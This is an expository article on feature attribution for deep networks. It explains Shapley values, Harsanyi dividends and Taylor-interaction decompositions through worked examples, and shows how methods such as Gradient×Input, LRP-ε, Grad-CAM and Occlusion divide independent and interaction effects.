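# Shapley values and Taylor interactions as attribution methods for deep networks

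## Attribution, masked inputs and the Shapley value

An attribution method scores how much each part of an input contributed to one output of a machine-learning model. Researchers have built many such methods for deep neural networks, which pass an input through many layers of simple arithmetic to produce an answer. Lundberg and Lee (2017) motivate this work in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* by noting that the most accurate models for large datasets are often hard even for experts to interpret.

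The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game, credits each part of the input with the average change it makes to the output as the parts are added one after another. Taylor interactions are a newer construction based on the Taylor expansion, which rewrites a function as a sum of powers and products of its inputs. In *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023), Deng, Zou and colleagues use the terms of this expansion to split a network's output into effects of single inputs and effects of inputs acting together. They prove that fourteen attribution methods, including the Shapley value, amount to different rules for dividing those effects.

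### What an attribution method takes in and returns

An attribution method takes a trained network f and one input x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and returns n numbers, one for each feature. A feature is whatever unit receives credit, such as a pixel, an image patch, a word or a table column. The output being explained has to be a single number, so for a classifier one picks a class and explains the network's probability or raw score for that class. The attributions change with the chosen class and with the input, since they describe one prediction at a time.

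Lundberg and Lee gave a picture of an 8 to a network that classifies handwritten digits and computed a score for every pixel, once for the class "8" and once for the class "3". A pixel's score is positive if it raises the probability of the class and negative if it lowers it. To test the scores, they erased the 20 percent of pixels whose removal, according to each method, would do most to turn the 8 into a 3, and measured how much the network's log odds changed.

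Suppose a text classifier labels film reviews as favourable or unfavourable based on their word counts, with each word as a feature. If the probability of "favourable" is 0.5 when every count is zero and 0.2 for the actual review, a Shapley-type method divides the drop of 0.3 among the words. For example, "dull" might get −0.25, "tedious" −0.15 and "charming" +0.10.

Attribution works the same way on tabular data. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) opens with the example of a Titanic passenger. A simple classifier gave her a 67 percent chance of survival, compared with 32 percent for passengers overall. Her sex accounted for the increase, while her third-class ticket lowered the prediction and her being an adult lowered it slightly. These scores explain the classifier's prediction and would be the same if that prediction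 had been wrong.

### Masked inputs and the value function

To say what a feature contributed, one needs to know what the network would have produced without it. The usual device is a masked input, in which some features keep their values and fixed substitutes, the baseline values, stand in for the rest. Write N for the set of all n features, S for the features that count as present, and b = (b₁, …, bₙ) for the baseline values. The masked input x_S then has

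(x_S)ᵢ = xᵢ if feature i is in S, and bᵢ if it is not.

In the film-review example, the natural baseline for a word is a count of zero. Images have several possible baselines, such as black, grey or the average of the neighbouring pixels.

The value function v(S) is the network's output when only the features in S count as present. If the absent features are set to fixed baseline values, v(S) is f(x_S), so v(N) is the output on the real input and v(∅) is the output on the baseline. Some authors instead average the output over many substitutes for the absent features.

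The crudest way to use a value function is to start from the full input, mask one feature, and record how much the output falls. Štrumbelj and Kononenko show how badly this can fail with the expression (1 OR 1), which equals 1. If the first value is hidden, the result is still known to be 1, so the first value seems irrelevant. The same is true of the second value, so neither gets any credit for the result. The two values are redundant, since either one is enough to determine the result, and masking only one at a time never changes it. One therefore has to measure a feature's effect alongside many different subsets of the other features.

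### The Shapley value

Shapley studied how players who can earn more together than apart should divide their earnings. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) illustrates the problem with a market for gloves. In a small case of this market, one player owns a right glove and two players own a left glove each. A pair sells for a dollar, and an odd glove is worth nothing. The problem is how the three players should divide the dollar.

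Shapley has the players arrive in random order and pays each one the amount their arrival adds to the group's worth. The owner of the right glove completes a pair unless she comes first, so she gets 2/3 of a dollar on average. Each left-glove owner completes a pair only by arriving second, after her. This happens in one of the six possible orders, so each of them gets 1/6 of a dollar on average.

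Put features in place of players and the network's output in place of money, and the result is an attribution method. The amount v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), by which the output changes when feature i joins the set S, is the marginal contribution of i to S. The Shapley value φᵢ is its average over all n! orders in which features can enter:

φᵢ = (1/n!) · Σ over all orders O of ( v(Pre ∪ {i}) − v(Pre) ),

where Pre stands for the features that precede i in the order O. Many orders share the same set of predecessors, and collecting them gives the subset form:

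φᵢ = Σ over all S ⊆ N∖{i} of ( |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ).

Here |S| is the number of features in S. The weight is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. There are |S|! ways to arrange the features before i and (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those after it. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, point out that the weights add up to one, so they form a probability distribution. One can draw a set from it by picking a size between 0 and n − 1, with all sizes equally likely, and then picking a set of that size at random. The feature's effects on almost empty inputs therefore count for as much, in total, as its effects on almost complete ones. The sum has 2ⁿ⁻¹ terms, so exact computation is infeasible for an image with thousands of pixels.

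### The study room

A toy example from Deng and colleagues is small enough to compute by hand. A network that recognises scenes has learned the function

f = 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book

as its score for "study room". Each input is 1 if the object is in the scene and 0 if it is not. Take a scene with all three objects, and let every baseline value be 0. The output is 5 on the full input and 0 on the baseline. A book alone brings the score to 3. Desk and lamp without a book give 0, and the extra 2 appears only when all three objects are there.

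Three features can enter in six orders. The table lists what each feature adds to the score at the moment it enters.

| Order of entry | Book adds | Desk adds | Lamp adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| book, desk, lamp | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| book, lamp, desk | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| desk, book, lamp | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| lamp, book, desk | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| desk, lamp, book | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| lamp, desk, book | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **22/6 = 11/3** | **4/6 = 2/3** | **4/6 = 2/3** |

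Each row sums to 5 because each order goes from the baseline to the full input, so the averages also sum to 5: 11/3 + 2/3 + 2/3 = 5. The subset form gives the same score for the book. The empty set has weight 1/3 and a marginal contribution of 3; {desk} and {lamp} each have weight 1/6 and a contribution of 3; {desk, lamp} has weight 1/3 and a contribution of 5. The weighted sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 5/3 = 11/3.

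Masking one feature at a time would give 5 for the book and 2 each for the desk and the lamp, a total of 9 for an output of 5. The same procedure assigned too little credit in the (1 OR 1) case, but here it assigns too much because it counts the joint effect of 2 in full for each of the three objects.

### Four axioms and one solution

Averaging over orders is one of many methods that would make the scores add up. It is usually justified as the only method that satisfies four conditions for a fair division.

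- Linearity: if one value function is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.
- Dummy: a feature that changes the output of no set it joins gets a score of zero.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every set containing neither of them get equal scores.
- Efficiency: the scores add up to v(N) − v(∅), the output on the full input minus the output with every feature absent. In work on attribution this property usually goes by the name of completeness.

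Shapley proved that the average given above is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms for every value function. His original list was shorter. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Shapley value* gives three axioms, with a stronger form of efficiency that implies that players who add nothing receive nothing.

The study room example shows how the axioms determine the attributions. Linearity allows us to treat 3·book and 2·desk·lamp·book separately and add the results. In the first term, the desk and the lamp are dummies, so they get nothing, and efficiency assigns all 3 to the book. In the second term, the three objects are interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency give each of them 2/3. The book therefore gets 11/3 in total and the others get 2/3 each, and we didn't have to consider any order of entry. The same reasoning works for any value function, because each one is a sum of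 such terms, one for each set of features, that contribute only when all the features in the set are present.

### From games to machine learning

The formula reached machine learning through statistics. Lundberg and Lee trace one line of this work back to Stan Lipovetsky and Michael Conklin, who used the formula in 2001 to divide credit among correlated inputs of a linear regression. Their method fits a new model for every subset of the inputs and compares the predictions with and without a given input. Štrumbelj and Kononenko did something similar for classifiers in 2009 and dropped the retraining in their 2010 paper. In that paper, they keep a single trained classifier and define the worth of S as its average prediction over all possible values of the absent features, minus its average prediction when no value is known. They first gave each feature an equal share of every joint effect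 it takes part in, then proved that the result is the Shapley value.

When both inputs to an OR are 1, masking either one alone leaves the output unchanged, so single-feature masking gives neither input any credit. The Shapley value credits both. If unknown inputs are equally likely to be 0 or 1, the output is 1 with probability 3/4 before either value is known. Learning one value raises that probability to 1, an increase of 1/4, and learning the other then adds nothing. Each input comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 1/8.

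Lundberg and Lee gave the approach its present name, SHAP, for Shapley additive explanations. They observed that six existing methods all explain a prediction as a constant plus one number for each feature that is present. Three of the six already used Shapley's formula. The others were LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on masked inputs, and DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which both pass scores backwards through the layers. Building on a 1985 result by the economist H. Peyton Young, Lundberg and Lee proved that only the Shapley values have this additive form and satisfy three properties: local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Local accuracy is another name for completeness. Missingness requires that absent features get a score of zero. Consistency requires that a feature's score not fall if the model changes so that the feature's marginal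 contribution rises or stays the same in every context. Linearity is not one of the three properties, which helps the case for the Shapley value, since a reader who sees no reason for scores to add across models may still accept consistency.

They also tested how people divide credit. In one test a sickness score was 5 with either fever or cough alone, 2 with both, and 0 with neither. Whichever symptom is added first raises the score by 5 and the second lowers it by 3, so the Shapley value of each is the average, 1. Thirty participants divided the credit for a score of 2, and in a second test 52 others divided a prize among three men. Their most common answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT. This is modest evidence, because it shows only that people find the division natural when they can see the whole rule, which nobody can in a deep network.

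SHAP has since become widely used, and Whitehouse and colleagues call it an "essential tool" for attributing importance to variables. But Shapley values require a rule for what happens when a player is absent, and a deep network has no such rule for its inputs. In the glove market, an absent player keeps her glove and the others trade with what they have. Shapley defined v(S) as what a coalition can be sure of winning whatever the outsiders do. He added that this value can be too pessimistic when outsiders could hurt the coalition only by hurting themselves, but for simple markets the rules of the game determine it. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, identify the lack of such a rule as a core challenge in explaining a deep network. A network computes its output from all its input slots at once, and every slot must hold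 a number. Lundberg and Lee acknowledge that most models "cannot handle arbitrary patterns of missing input values" and replace the missing values with an average.

The uniqueness theorem takes v as given, so it does not help us choose v. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) judge that the value function is often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution. The study room example supports this. Suppose we represent an absent desk or lamp by 1 instead of 0, perhaps because nearly every room in the data has both. The baseline output is still 0 and the full output is still 5, but the desk and the lamp now never change the output, so the Shapley value gives 5 to the book and 0 to the other two. These scores satisfy all four axioms for the new value function, just as the scores 11/3, 2/3 and 2/3 do for the value function that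 represents absence by 0.

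## Splitting a network's output into independent and interaction effects

The study room score was easy to divide because its formula was known, with one term for the book and one for the three objects together. Nobody can read such a formula off the weights of a trained network, but the network's outputs on masked inputs are enough to construct one. Its terms are the Harsanyi dividends, named after the economist John Harsanyi, who used them in a 1963 paper on bargaining among many players.

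### The Harsanyi dividend

The Harsanyi dividend H(S) of a set of features S is the part of v(S) that appears only when all the features in S are present. One finds it by starting with the smallest sets and working upwards. The dividend of a single feature is v({i}) − v(∅), the change in the output when i alone takes its real value and everything else stays masked. For a larger set, one takes the whole change v(S) − v(∅) and subtracts the dividends of all the smaller sets inside S:

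H(S) = v(S) − v(∅) − Σ over all non-empty T ⊊ S of H(T).

For two features this comes to H({1,2}) = v({1,2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅). Working the recursion out for sets of any size gives a formula that uses only the network's outputs:

H(S) = Σ over all T ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v(T).

The sign is plus for S itself, minus for the sets with one feature fewer, plus for those with two fewer, and so on. For the empty set the formula gives H(∅) = v(∅), the output on the baseline. Mathematicians call this operation the Möbius transform, and *Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) uses it under that name to analyse attribution methods.

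The study room function, 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, has eight masked inputs and so eight dividends. As before, all three objects are in the scene and every baseline value is 0.

| Features present | v(S) | Calculation | H(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| book | 3 | 3 − 0 | 3 |
| desk | 0 | 0 − 0 | 0 |
| lamp | 0 | 0 − 0 | 0 |
| book, desk | 3 | 3 − 3 − 0 + 0 | 0 |
| book, lamp | 3 | 3 − 3 − 0 + 0 | 0 |
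| desk, lamp | 0 | 0 − 0 − 0 + 0 | 0 |
| book, desk, lamp | 5 | 5 − 3 − 3 − 0 + 3 + 0 + 0 − 0 | 2 |

The two non-zero dividends equal the values of the function's two terms. The 3 is an independent effect, the part of the output due to one feature alone. The 2 is an interaction effect, the part due to several features acting together.

Ren and colleagues prove that the dividend of S together with another feature i equals the dividend of S when i is always present, minus the dividend of S when i is always absent. In the study room, the desk and lamp have a joint effect of 2 when a book is present and 0 when it is absent, so the dividend of all three is 2 − 0 = 2. A three-way interaction is therefore the amount by which one feature changes the interaction between the other two.

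Dividends can be negative. Lundberg and Lee's sickness score was 5 with fever or cough alone and 2 with both, so each symptom has a dividend of 5 and the pair has 2 − 5 − 5 + 0 = −8. *TN-SHAP-G*, a 2026 paper on computing Shapley values and interactions, follows the usual convention of treating a positive pairwise interaction as a sign that two features reinforce each other and a negative one as a sign of redundancy. Here the two symptoms are more than redundant, because adding the second lowers the score from 5 to 2.

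### Rebuilding the output on every masked input

The dividends of all the subsets of S, including the empty set, add up to v(S):

v(S) = Σ over all T ⊆ S of H(T).

For each of the 2ⁿ sets of features, the network's output equals the sum of the dividends of that set's subsets. In the study room example, the four subsets of the book and the lamp have dividends of 0, 3, 0 and 0, which sum to the output of 3. All eight dividends sum to 5, the output when all three features are present.

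To prove it in general, Ren and colleagues substitute the formula for H(T) into the sum and count how often each output v(L) occurs. If L lacks some of the features in S, v(L) occurs once for each subset of the missing features, with a plus sign when the subset's size is even and a minus sign when it is odd. These terms cancel because a non-empty set has as many subsets of even size as of odd size. Only v(S), which has no missing features, remains.

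The dividends are also the only numbers that reproduce all the outputs in this way. The baseline output determines H(∅). The outputs with one feature present then determine the single-feature dividends, the outputs with two features present determine the pair dividends, and so on up to the full input.

Each dividend therefore works like a logical AND, contributing to the output only when every feature in its set is present. Ren, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, illustrate this with the sentence "sit down and take it easy". The words "take", "it" and "easy" together mean "calm down", and masking any one of them removes that contribution. They call such a set of words an interactive concept and its dividend a causal effect. By "causal" they mean the mathematical relation between the network's input and its output, not causes in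 the world that the data describe.

They also say that the exact match on all 2ⁿ masked inputs guarantees that the dividends faithfully represent the network's inference logic. The match alone doesn't show this. There are as many dividends as masked inputs, so dividends can reproduce any table of 2ⁿ numbers, including the outputs of an untrained network or a list of random values. A person would probably describe the sickness rule as "5 for one symptom, 2 for both", without thinking of an effect of −8. The dividends describe the same rule correctly as a sum of AND terms, but a network need not compute it that way. The argument depends more on the further empirical claim that only a few of a trained network's dividends are large.

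### The Shapley value as an equal split

Dividends also explain what the Shapley value does with joint effects. When feature i joins a set S, the output already includes every dividend inside S. The new ones belong to the sets that consist of i and some members of S:

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) = Σ over all T ⊆ S of H(T ∪ {i}).

Now let the features enter in random order. A set's dividend appears in the output at the moment the last of its members arrives, and that member gets the whole amount as part of its marginal contribution. In a random order each member is equally likely to arrive last. On average, then, every member of the set gets the same share:

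φᵢ = Σ over all S that contain i of H(S) / |S|.

The axioms produced this division in the study room example. In the sickness example, fever and cough each get 5 − 8/2 = 1, the same as before.

Harsanyi had already proved this result, and Ren and colleagues give an algebraic proof that starts from the dividends and derives Shapley's formula. Completeness follows because the shares of each dividend add up to that dividend, and the dividends of all non-empty sets add up to v(N) − v(∅).

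The Shapley value, whose formula has 2ⁿ⁻¹ marginal contributions, thus gives each feature its own independent effect and an equal share of every interaction effect it takes part in. Other attribution methods divide the effects differently. Deng and colleagues needed a finer decomposition than the dividends to compare these methods, because several of them use the network's derivatives, which the dividends don't contain.

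### The Taylor expansion of a network

A Taylor expansion rebuilds a function from its derivatives at a single point. For a function of one variable, expanded around the point b, it is

f(x) = f(b) + f′(b) · (x − b) + f″(b)/2 · (x − b)² + f‴(b)/6 · (x − b)³ + …

The first-derivative term extends the slope at b in a straight line, and the higher-derivative terms correct for how the function bends. A function of many variables has terms like these for each variable, plus terms that multiply different variables together.

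Deng and colleagues expand the network f around the baseline b. They label each term with a degree vector κ = (κ₁, …, κₙ), which lists the power to which each feature occurs in it. The term with degree vector κ is

I(κ) = 1/(κ₁! ⋯ κₙ!) · ∂^(κ₁+…+κₙ) f(b) / (∂x₁^κ₁ ⋯ ∂xₙ^κₙ) · (x₁ − b₁)^κ₁ ⋯ (xₙ − bₙ)^κₙ.

The derivative in the middle depends only on the network and the baseline. The product at the end depends on how far each input feature lies from its baseline value. A feature with κᵢ = 0 doesn't occur in the term, since its factor is 1.

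Their example comes from face recognition. Suppose the expansion contains the term

c · (x_eye − b_eye)² · (x_nose − b_nose) · (x_mouth − b_mouth).

The term's degree vector has a 2 for the eye, a 1 each for the nose and the mouth, and a 0 for every other feature. Deng and colleagues assign the term to the set {eye, nose, mouth} and call it a Taylor interaction of those three features. The term belongs to the fourth order of the Taylor expansion because its total degree is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, but its order as an interaction is 3 because it involves three features.

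The next step is to collect the terms by the features that occur in them. For each feature i, let ψ(i) be the sum of all terms that contain i and no other feature, whatever the power. For each set S of two or more features, let J(S) be the sum of all terms that contain every feature in S and no others. Every term beyond the constant f(b) falls into exactly one of these groups, so

f(x) = f(b) + Σ over all features i of ψ(i) + Σ over all S with |S| ≥ 2 of J(S).

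Deng and colleagues call ψ(i) the generic independent effect of i and J(S) the generic interaction effect of S. The study room function is a polynomial, so its expansion around zero is the function itself. It has a term of total degree 1 for the book, with value 3, and a term of total degree 3 for the three objects, with value 2.

"Independent" here means independent of the other features as long as they stay at their baseline values. Representing an absent desk or lamp by 1 instead of 0 gave the book all the credit earlier, and the expansion around that baseline shows why:

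f = 5·book + 2·book·(desk − 1) + 2·book·(lamp − 1) + 2·book·(desk − 1)·(lamp − 1).

In a scene with all three objects, every term but the first is zero, so the book now has an independent effect of 5 and there are no interactions. Changing the baseline has turned an interaction effect into an independent effect, although the function and the scene are the same.

### Why the two decompositions agree

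In the study room, the Taylor groups and the Harsanyi dividends have the same values. Deng and colleagues prove that this holds in general, with J(S) = H(S) for every set S of two or more features. They also prove it for single features, so ψ(i) = v({i}) − v(∅).

The proof rests on what masking does to a single term. Masking a feature sets xᵢ to bᵢ, which makes the factor (xᵢ − bᵢ) zero. If the feature occurs in a term to any power above zero, the whole term becomes zero. A term that doesn't contain the feature keeps its value. On a masked input with only the features in T present, the surviving terms are therefore those whose features all lie in T, and they have the same values as on the full input. Adding them up by groups gives

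v(T) = f(b) + the sum of ψ(i) over all i in T + the sum of J(S) over all S ⊆ T with |S| ≥ 2.

These are the equations that the Harsanyi dividends satisfy. Since they have only one solution, the Taylor groups and the dividends must be equal.

The function f(x₁, x₂) = e^(x₁+x₂) illustrates the theorem for a group with infinitely many terms. With baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the output is 1 at the baseline, about 2.72 with one feature present and about 7.39 with both. The dividend of the pair is therefore 7.39 − 2.72 − 2.72 + 1 = 2.95. In the Taylor expansion, the term x₁x₂ contributes 1. The terms x₁²x₂/2 and x₁x₂²/2 bring the sum to 2, those of total degree 4 bring it to about 2.58, and the remaining terms bring it to 2.95. An expansion that stopped at second derivatives would include only about a third of the interaction.

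### A ReLU function that breaks the equality

Deng and colleagues state the theorem without conditions, but their proof expands the network's output on every masked input as an infinite Taylor series around the baseline. This requires the network to have derivatives of every order at the baseline, and the series to converge to the network's actual output at each masked input.

Many deep networks fail this requirement because they use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero: relu(z) = max(z, 0). Deng and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that ReLU networks are not differentiable, so that the Taylor expansion does not apply to them. A small counterexample, which is not from their paper and takes a few lines to check, shows that the trouble goes beyond missing derivatives. Consider the function

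f(x₁, x₂) = relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). Its four outputs are

- v(∅) = relu(−1) = 0
- v({1}) = relu(0) = 0
- v({2}) = relu(0) = 0
- v({1,2}) = relu(1) = 1

The dividend of the pair is H({1,2}) = 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. At the baseline, however, the sum inside the ReLU is −1, and it stays negative for all nearby inputs. The function is 0 throughout this region, so all its derivatives at the baseline are zero. Every term of the Taylor series is therefore zero, and J({1,2}) = 0.

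The function computes an AND of its two inputs, about the simplest interaction a network could learn. The Shapley value gives each feature 1/2. Splitting the Taylor terms would give each feature 0 and leave the whole output of 1 unexplained.

The same thing happens on a larger scale in a network built only from linear layers and ReLUs. Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space consists of many regions and the output is a linear function of the input within each one. Almost every baseline lies inside one of these regions, where all second and higher derivatives are zero. The Taylor expansion around such a baseline therefore contains no interactions, however large the dividends are.

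### Replacing ReLU with softplus

Deng and colleagues suggest studying networks that use softplus, a smooth approximation of ReLU, to gain insight into how ReLU networks work. With a parameter β that sets how sharply it bends, softplus is

softplus(z) = (1/β) · ln(1 + e^(βz)).

Softplus is commonly used with β = 1, and its curve approaches ReLU as β grows. It has derivatives of every order everywhere, so the objection in the footnote does not apply to it.

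A Taylor series converges only up to the distance from its expansion point to the function's nearest singularity, real or complex. Softplus has singularities where 1 + e^(βz) = 0. No real z satisfies this equation, but z = iπ/β does. In the counterexample, z = x₁ + x₂ − 1 moves from −1 at the baseline to 1 on the full input, a distance of 2. The distance from −1 to the nearest singularity is √(1 + π²/β²), which exceeds 2 only if β is below π/√3, or about 1.81.

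The table gives the results of this calculation for several values of β, with ReLU for comparison.

| Activation | Dividend of {1,2} | Taylor series at the full input |
|---|---|---|
| softplus, β = 1 | 0.24 | converges to the output |
| softplus, β = 1.8 | 0.40 | converges to the output |
| softplus, β = 10 | 0.86 | diverges |
| softplus, β = 100 | 0.99 | diverges |
| ReLU | 1 | converges to 0, but the output is 1 |

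For this function, a gentle softplus satisfies the theorem, but its interaction is less than half of the one it is supposed to approximate. Making the softplus sharper brings the interaction close to the right value, but the Taylor series then no longer converges. The series may not converge for real networks either, because they chain many such steps and the distance from a black image to a photograph can be large.

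Other smooth activations can have the same problem. The sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, has a Taylor series around zero that diverges for inputs above π or below −π.

The dividends depend only on the network's outputs on masked inputs, so they exist for both ReLU and softplus networks, and the Shapley value divides each one equally among the inputs involved in it. However, the dividends cannot always be expressed in terms of the network's derivatives at the baseline.

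### Expansions that need no derivatives of the network

One way around the problem is to apply the Taylor expansion to a different function. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, treat each feature as simply present or absent and expand what game theorists call the multilinear extension of v. Suppose each feature i is present with probability zᵢ, independently of the others. The multilinear extension g(z₁, …, zₙ) is the average of v over the sets that result. In terms of the dividends it is

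g(z) = Σ over all S of H(S) · (the product of zᵢ over all i in S),

because a dividend counts only when all its features are present, and the product is the probability of that.

This function, g, is a polynomial in which no variable has a power above one, so its Taylor series around zero is finite and exact. The dividend of a set is the derivative of g taken once with respect to each member of the set, evaluated at zero. For relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1), with the same baseline and input as before, g is z₁z₂. Its mixed derivative is 1, the value that the Taylor expansion of the network itself did not give.

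Dhamdhere and colleagues use this expansion to give credit to groups of features up to a chosen size. *Faith-Shap* (2022) restates their result as a truncated Taylor series in which sets below the chosen size receive their own dividends and a remainder term contains all the larger interactions.

The Shapley value can also be computed from the multilinear extension. If all features are present with the same probability t, the derivative of g with respect to zᵢ is the average marginal contribution of i at that t, and the Shapley value is the average of this derivative over all t from 0 to 1. For the book in the study room, g is 3·z_book + 2·z_book·z_desk·z_lamp, so the derivative is 3 + 2t², which averages to 3 + 2/3 = 11/3. In general, a dividend shared by k features contributes H(S) · tᵏ⁻¹ to the derivative for each of them. This averages to H(S)/k, so each feature again gets an equal share.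 *TN-SHAP-G* uses a similar integral, with second derivatives, to measure the interaction between two features.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn keep the inputs continuous and don't use derivatives. They apply the Möbius transform at every input x, which gives each set of features a function of x, called a synergy function, instead of a single number. They prove that every function on a bounded range of inputs splits into synergy functions in exactly one way, given modest assumptions about what counts as a pure interaction. If both inputs range from 0 to 1 and the baseline is (0, 0), the synergy function of the pair in the counterexample is relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1) itself.

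Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use products of powers, such as x₁²x₂, when they analyse gradient-based methods. They limit those results to analytic functions, which equal their own Taylor series near every point, so the results don't cover ReLU networks. The multilinear extension avoids this restriction but loses some detail. In a polynomial network, x₁x₂ and x₁²x₂ both add to the dividend of the same pair, and g contains only their sum. That sum is enough to compute the Shapley value, but Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along the path from the baseline to the input, treats the two terms differently.

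## Fourteen attribution methods as rules for dividing the same effects

The Shapley value gives each feature its independent effect and an equal share of every interaction it takes part in. Most other attribution methods came from practical ideas, such as following a gradient or blanking out part of an image, and their inventors did not present them as ways to divide effects.

Researchers had looked for common ground among these methods before. Deng and colleagues counted six methods covered by Lundberg and Lee's additive form, in which an explanation is a constant plus one number per feature. Marco Ancona and colleagues rewrote five as the input multiplied by a modified gradient in 2018, and Wojciech Samek and colleagues later described four as first-order Taylor expansions. The additive form does not specify how a method computes its numbers. A first-order expansion does, but it contains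 no interactions because each of its terms involves a single feature.

Deng and her co-authors began with seven methods and extended the list to fourteen in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021). Their 2023 paper also covers fourteen, but with Prediction Difference in place of Expected DeepLIFT. The larger change is that in 2023 they expand the network around the baseline instead of the input, which affects what some of the formulas mean.

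### The common form

Let ψ(j) be the independent effect of feature j and J(S) the interaction effect of the set S, as before. Deng and colleagues write the score of feature i as

aᵢ = Σ over all features j of w(i, j) · ψ(j) + Σ over all S with |S| ≥ 2 of w(i, S) · J(S).

The weight w(i, j) is the fraction of feature j's independent effect that goes to feature i, and w(i, S) is the fraction of the interaction effect of S that goes to i. Most of the methods give a feature all of its own independent effect and none of any other feature's, so they differ mainly in how they divide interaction effects. In the study room example, the book scores 11/3 under a method that gives it a third of its interaction with the desk and the lamp, and 5 under a method that gives it the whole interaction.

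For some methods, the formula needs a separate weight for each Taylor term. Consider f = x₁²·x₂ − x₁·x₂² with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The two terms are 1 and −1, so the interaction effect of the pair is 0. Integrated Gradients splits each term between the features in proportion to their exponents, which gives the first feature 1/3 and the second −1/3. No weight w(i, S) multiplied by 0 equals 1/3, so the formula has to weight the two terms separately.

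The journal version, *Unifying Fourteen Post-Hoc Attribution Methods With Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2024), concludes that the fourteen methods "share the same core mechanism". The common form alone is weak support for this, because almost any list of scores would fit it if the weights could be chosen separately for every input. The result is informative because most of the weights follow simple rules fixed in advance, such as "an equal share for each feature in the term", that can be compared.

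### Gradient×Input, LRP-ε and Grad-CAM

Gradient×Input multiplies each feature by the derivative of the output with respect to it:

aᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ.

For a linear function such as 3x₁ + 2x₂, Gradient×Input gives each feature exactly what it adds to the output. For other functions, it treats the slope at the input as constant down to zero. According to Deng and colleagues, the score equals the first-degree Taylor term of feature i, so the method gives that term weight 1 and everything else, including all interactions, weight 0.

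The statement doesn't hold for an expansion around the baseline, because Gradient×Input uses the derivatives at the input. For example, if f = x₁·x₂ and the input is (1, 1), both derivatives at the input are 1, so Gradient×Input gives each feature a score of 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), the first-degree terms of the expansion are 0 because both derivatives are 0 there. The only term left is the interaction x₁·x₂ = 1, and the stated formula gives it no weight.

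The proof in the 2023 paper in fact expands around the input, as the 2021 version did throughout. For the same function that expansion is

f = 1 + (x₁ − 1) + (x₂ − 1) + (x₁ − 1)·(x₂ − 1).

At the baseline its terms are 1, −1, −1 and 1. Moving from the baseline to the input removes all but the constant, so the output rises by 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Gradient×Input includes the two 1s but omits the −1. The formula is correct in this expansion, but its "independent effects" differ from those the other methods divide. They are a feature's effects while the other features keep their real values, whereas ψ(i) is its effect while the others are masked.

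Gradient×Input fits the expansion around a baseline of zero if one changes the weights so that feature i receives κᵢ times each term, where κᵢ is the power of xᵢ in that term. Differentiating a term with respect to xᵢ multiplies it by κᵢ and lowers the power of xᵢ by one, and multiplying by xᵢ restores the power. This calculation, which is not in the paper, assumes that the Taylor series converges at the input. In the study room, every power is 1, so the book scores 3 + 2 = 5 and the desk and the lamp score 2 each. The paper's formula, applied at the baseline, would give the book 3 and the desk and the lamp 0 each.

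LRP-ε is one of several rules for layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes scores backwards from the output. A neuron has output y = σ(z₁ + … + zₙ + s), where σ is the activation function, s is a constant called the bias, and zᵢ is the i-th incoming value multiplied by its weight. LRP-ε multiplies the neuron's score by zᵢ / (z₁ + … + zₙ + s) to get the i-th input's share. A small number ε added to the denominator prevents division by zero.

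If σ is ReLU and the neuron is active, y equals the sum in the denominator. Each input to a neuron with score y then receives zᵢ, which is its value times the derivative. An inactive neuron passes nothing on, and its derivative is also zero. Repeating this through the layers gives the same scores as Gradient×Input, apart from the effect of ε. Ancona and colleagues proved this equivalence, and Deng and colleagues use it to extend their formula to LRP-ε. This extension therefore holds for ReLU networks, which have almost no Taylor interactions to divide, but not in general for the smooth networks that the rest of the theory covers.

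Grad-CAM works on a convolutional layer, where each channel is a grid of activations that responds to some visual pattern. It averages the gradient of the class score over each channel, multiplies the channel's activations by that average, and adds the results across channels at each location. A final ReLU sets negative scores to zero. Grad-CAM therefore gives credit to locations in the layer, and one has to enlarge the grid of scores to the size of the image to get a heat map.

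Deng and colleagues analyse Grad-CAM's scores before the final ReLU. They treat the part of the network above the chosen layer as a linear function of the channel averages, with coefficients taken from the gradients. A linear function has only first-degree terms, and Grad-CAM gives each activation its own term. The analysis is exact for this linear function, but it describes the network only as far as the layers above the chosen one behave linearly.

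### Methods that mask a feature and record the change

Occlusion-1 masks one feature i and scores it by the resulting drop in the output, aᵢ = f(x) − f(x with feature i masked). Masking i removes every effect that involves i and leaves the others unchanged. The score is therefore the independent effect of i plus the interaction effect of every set that contains i, each with weight 1.

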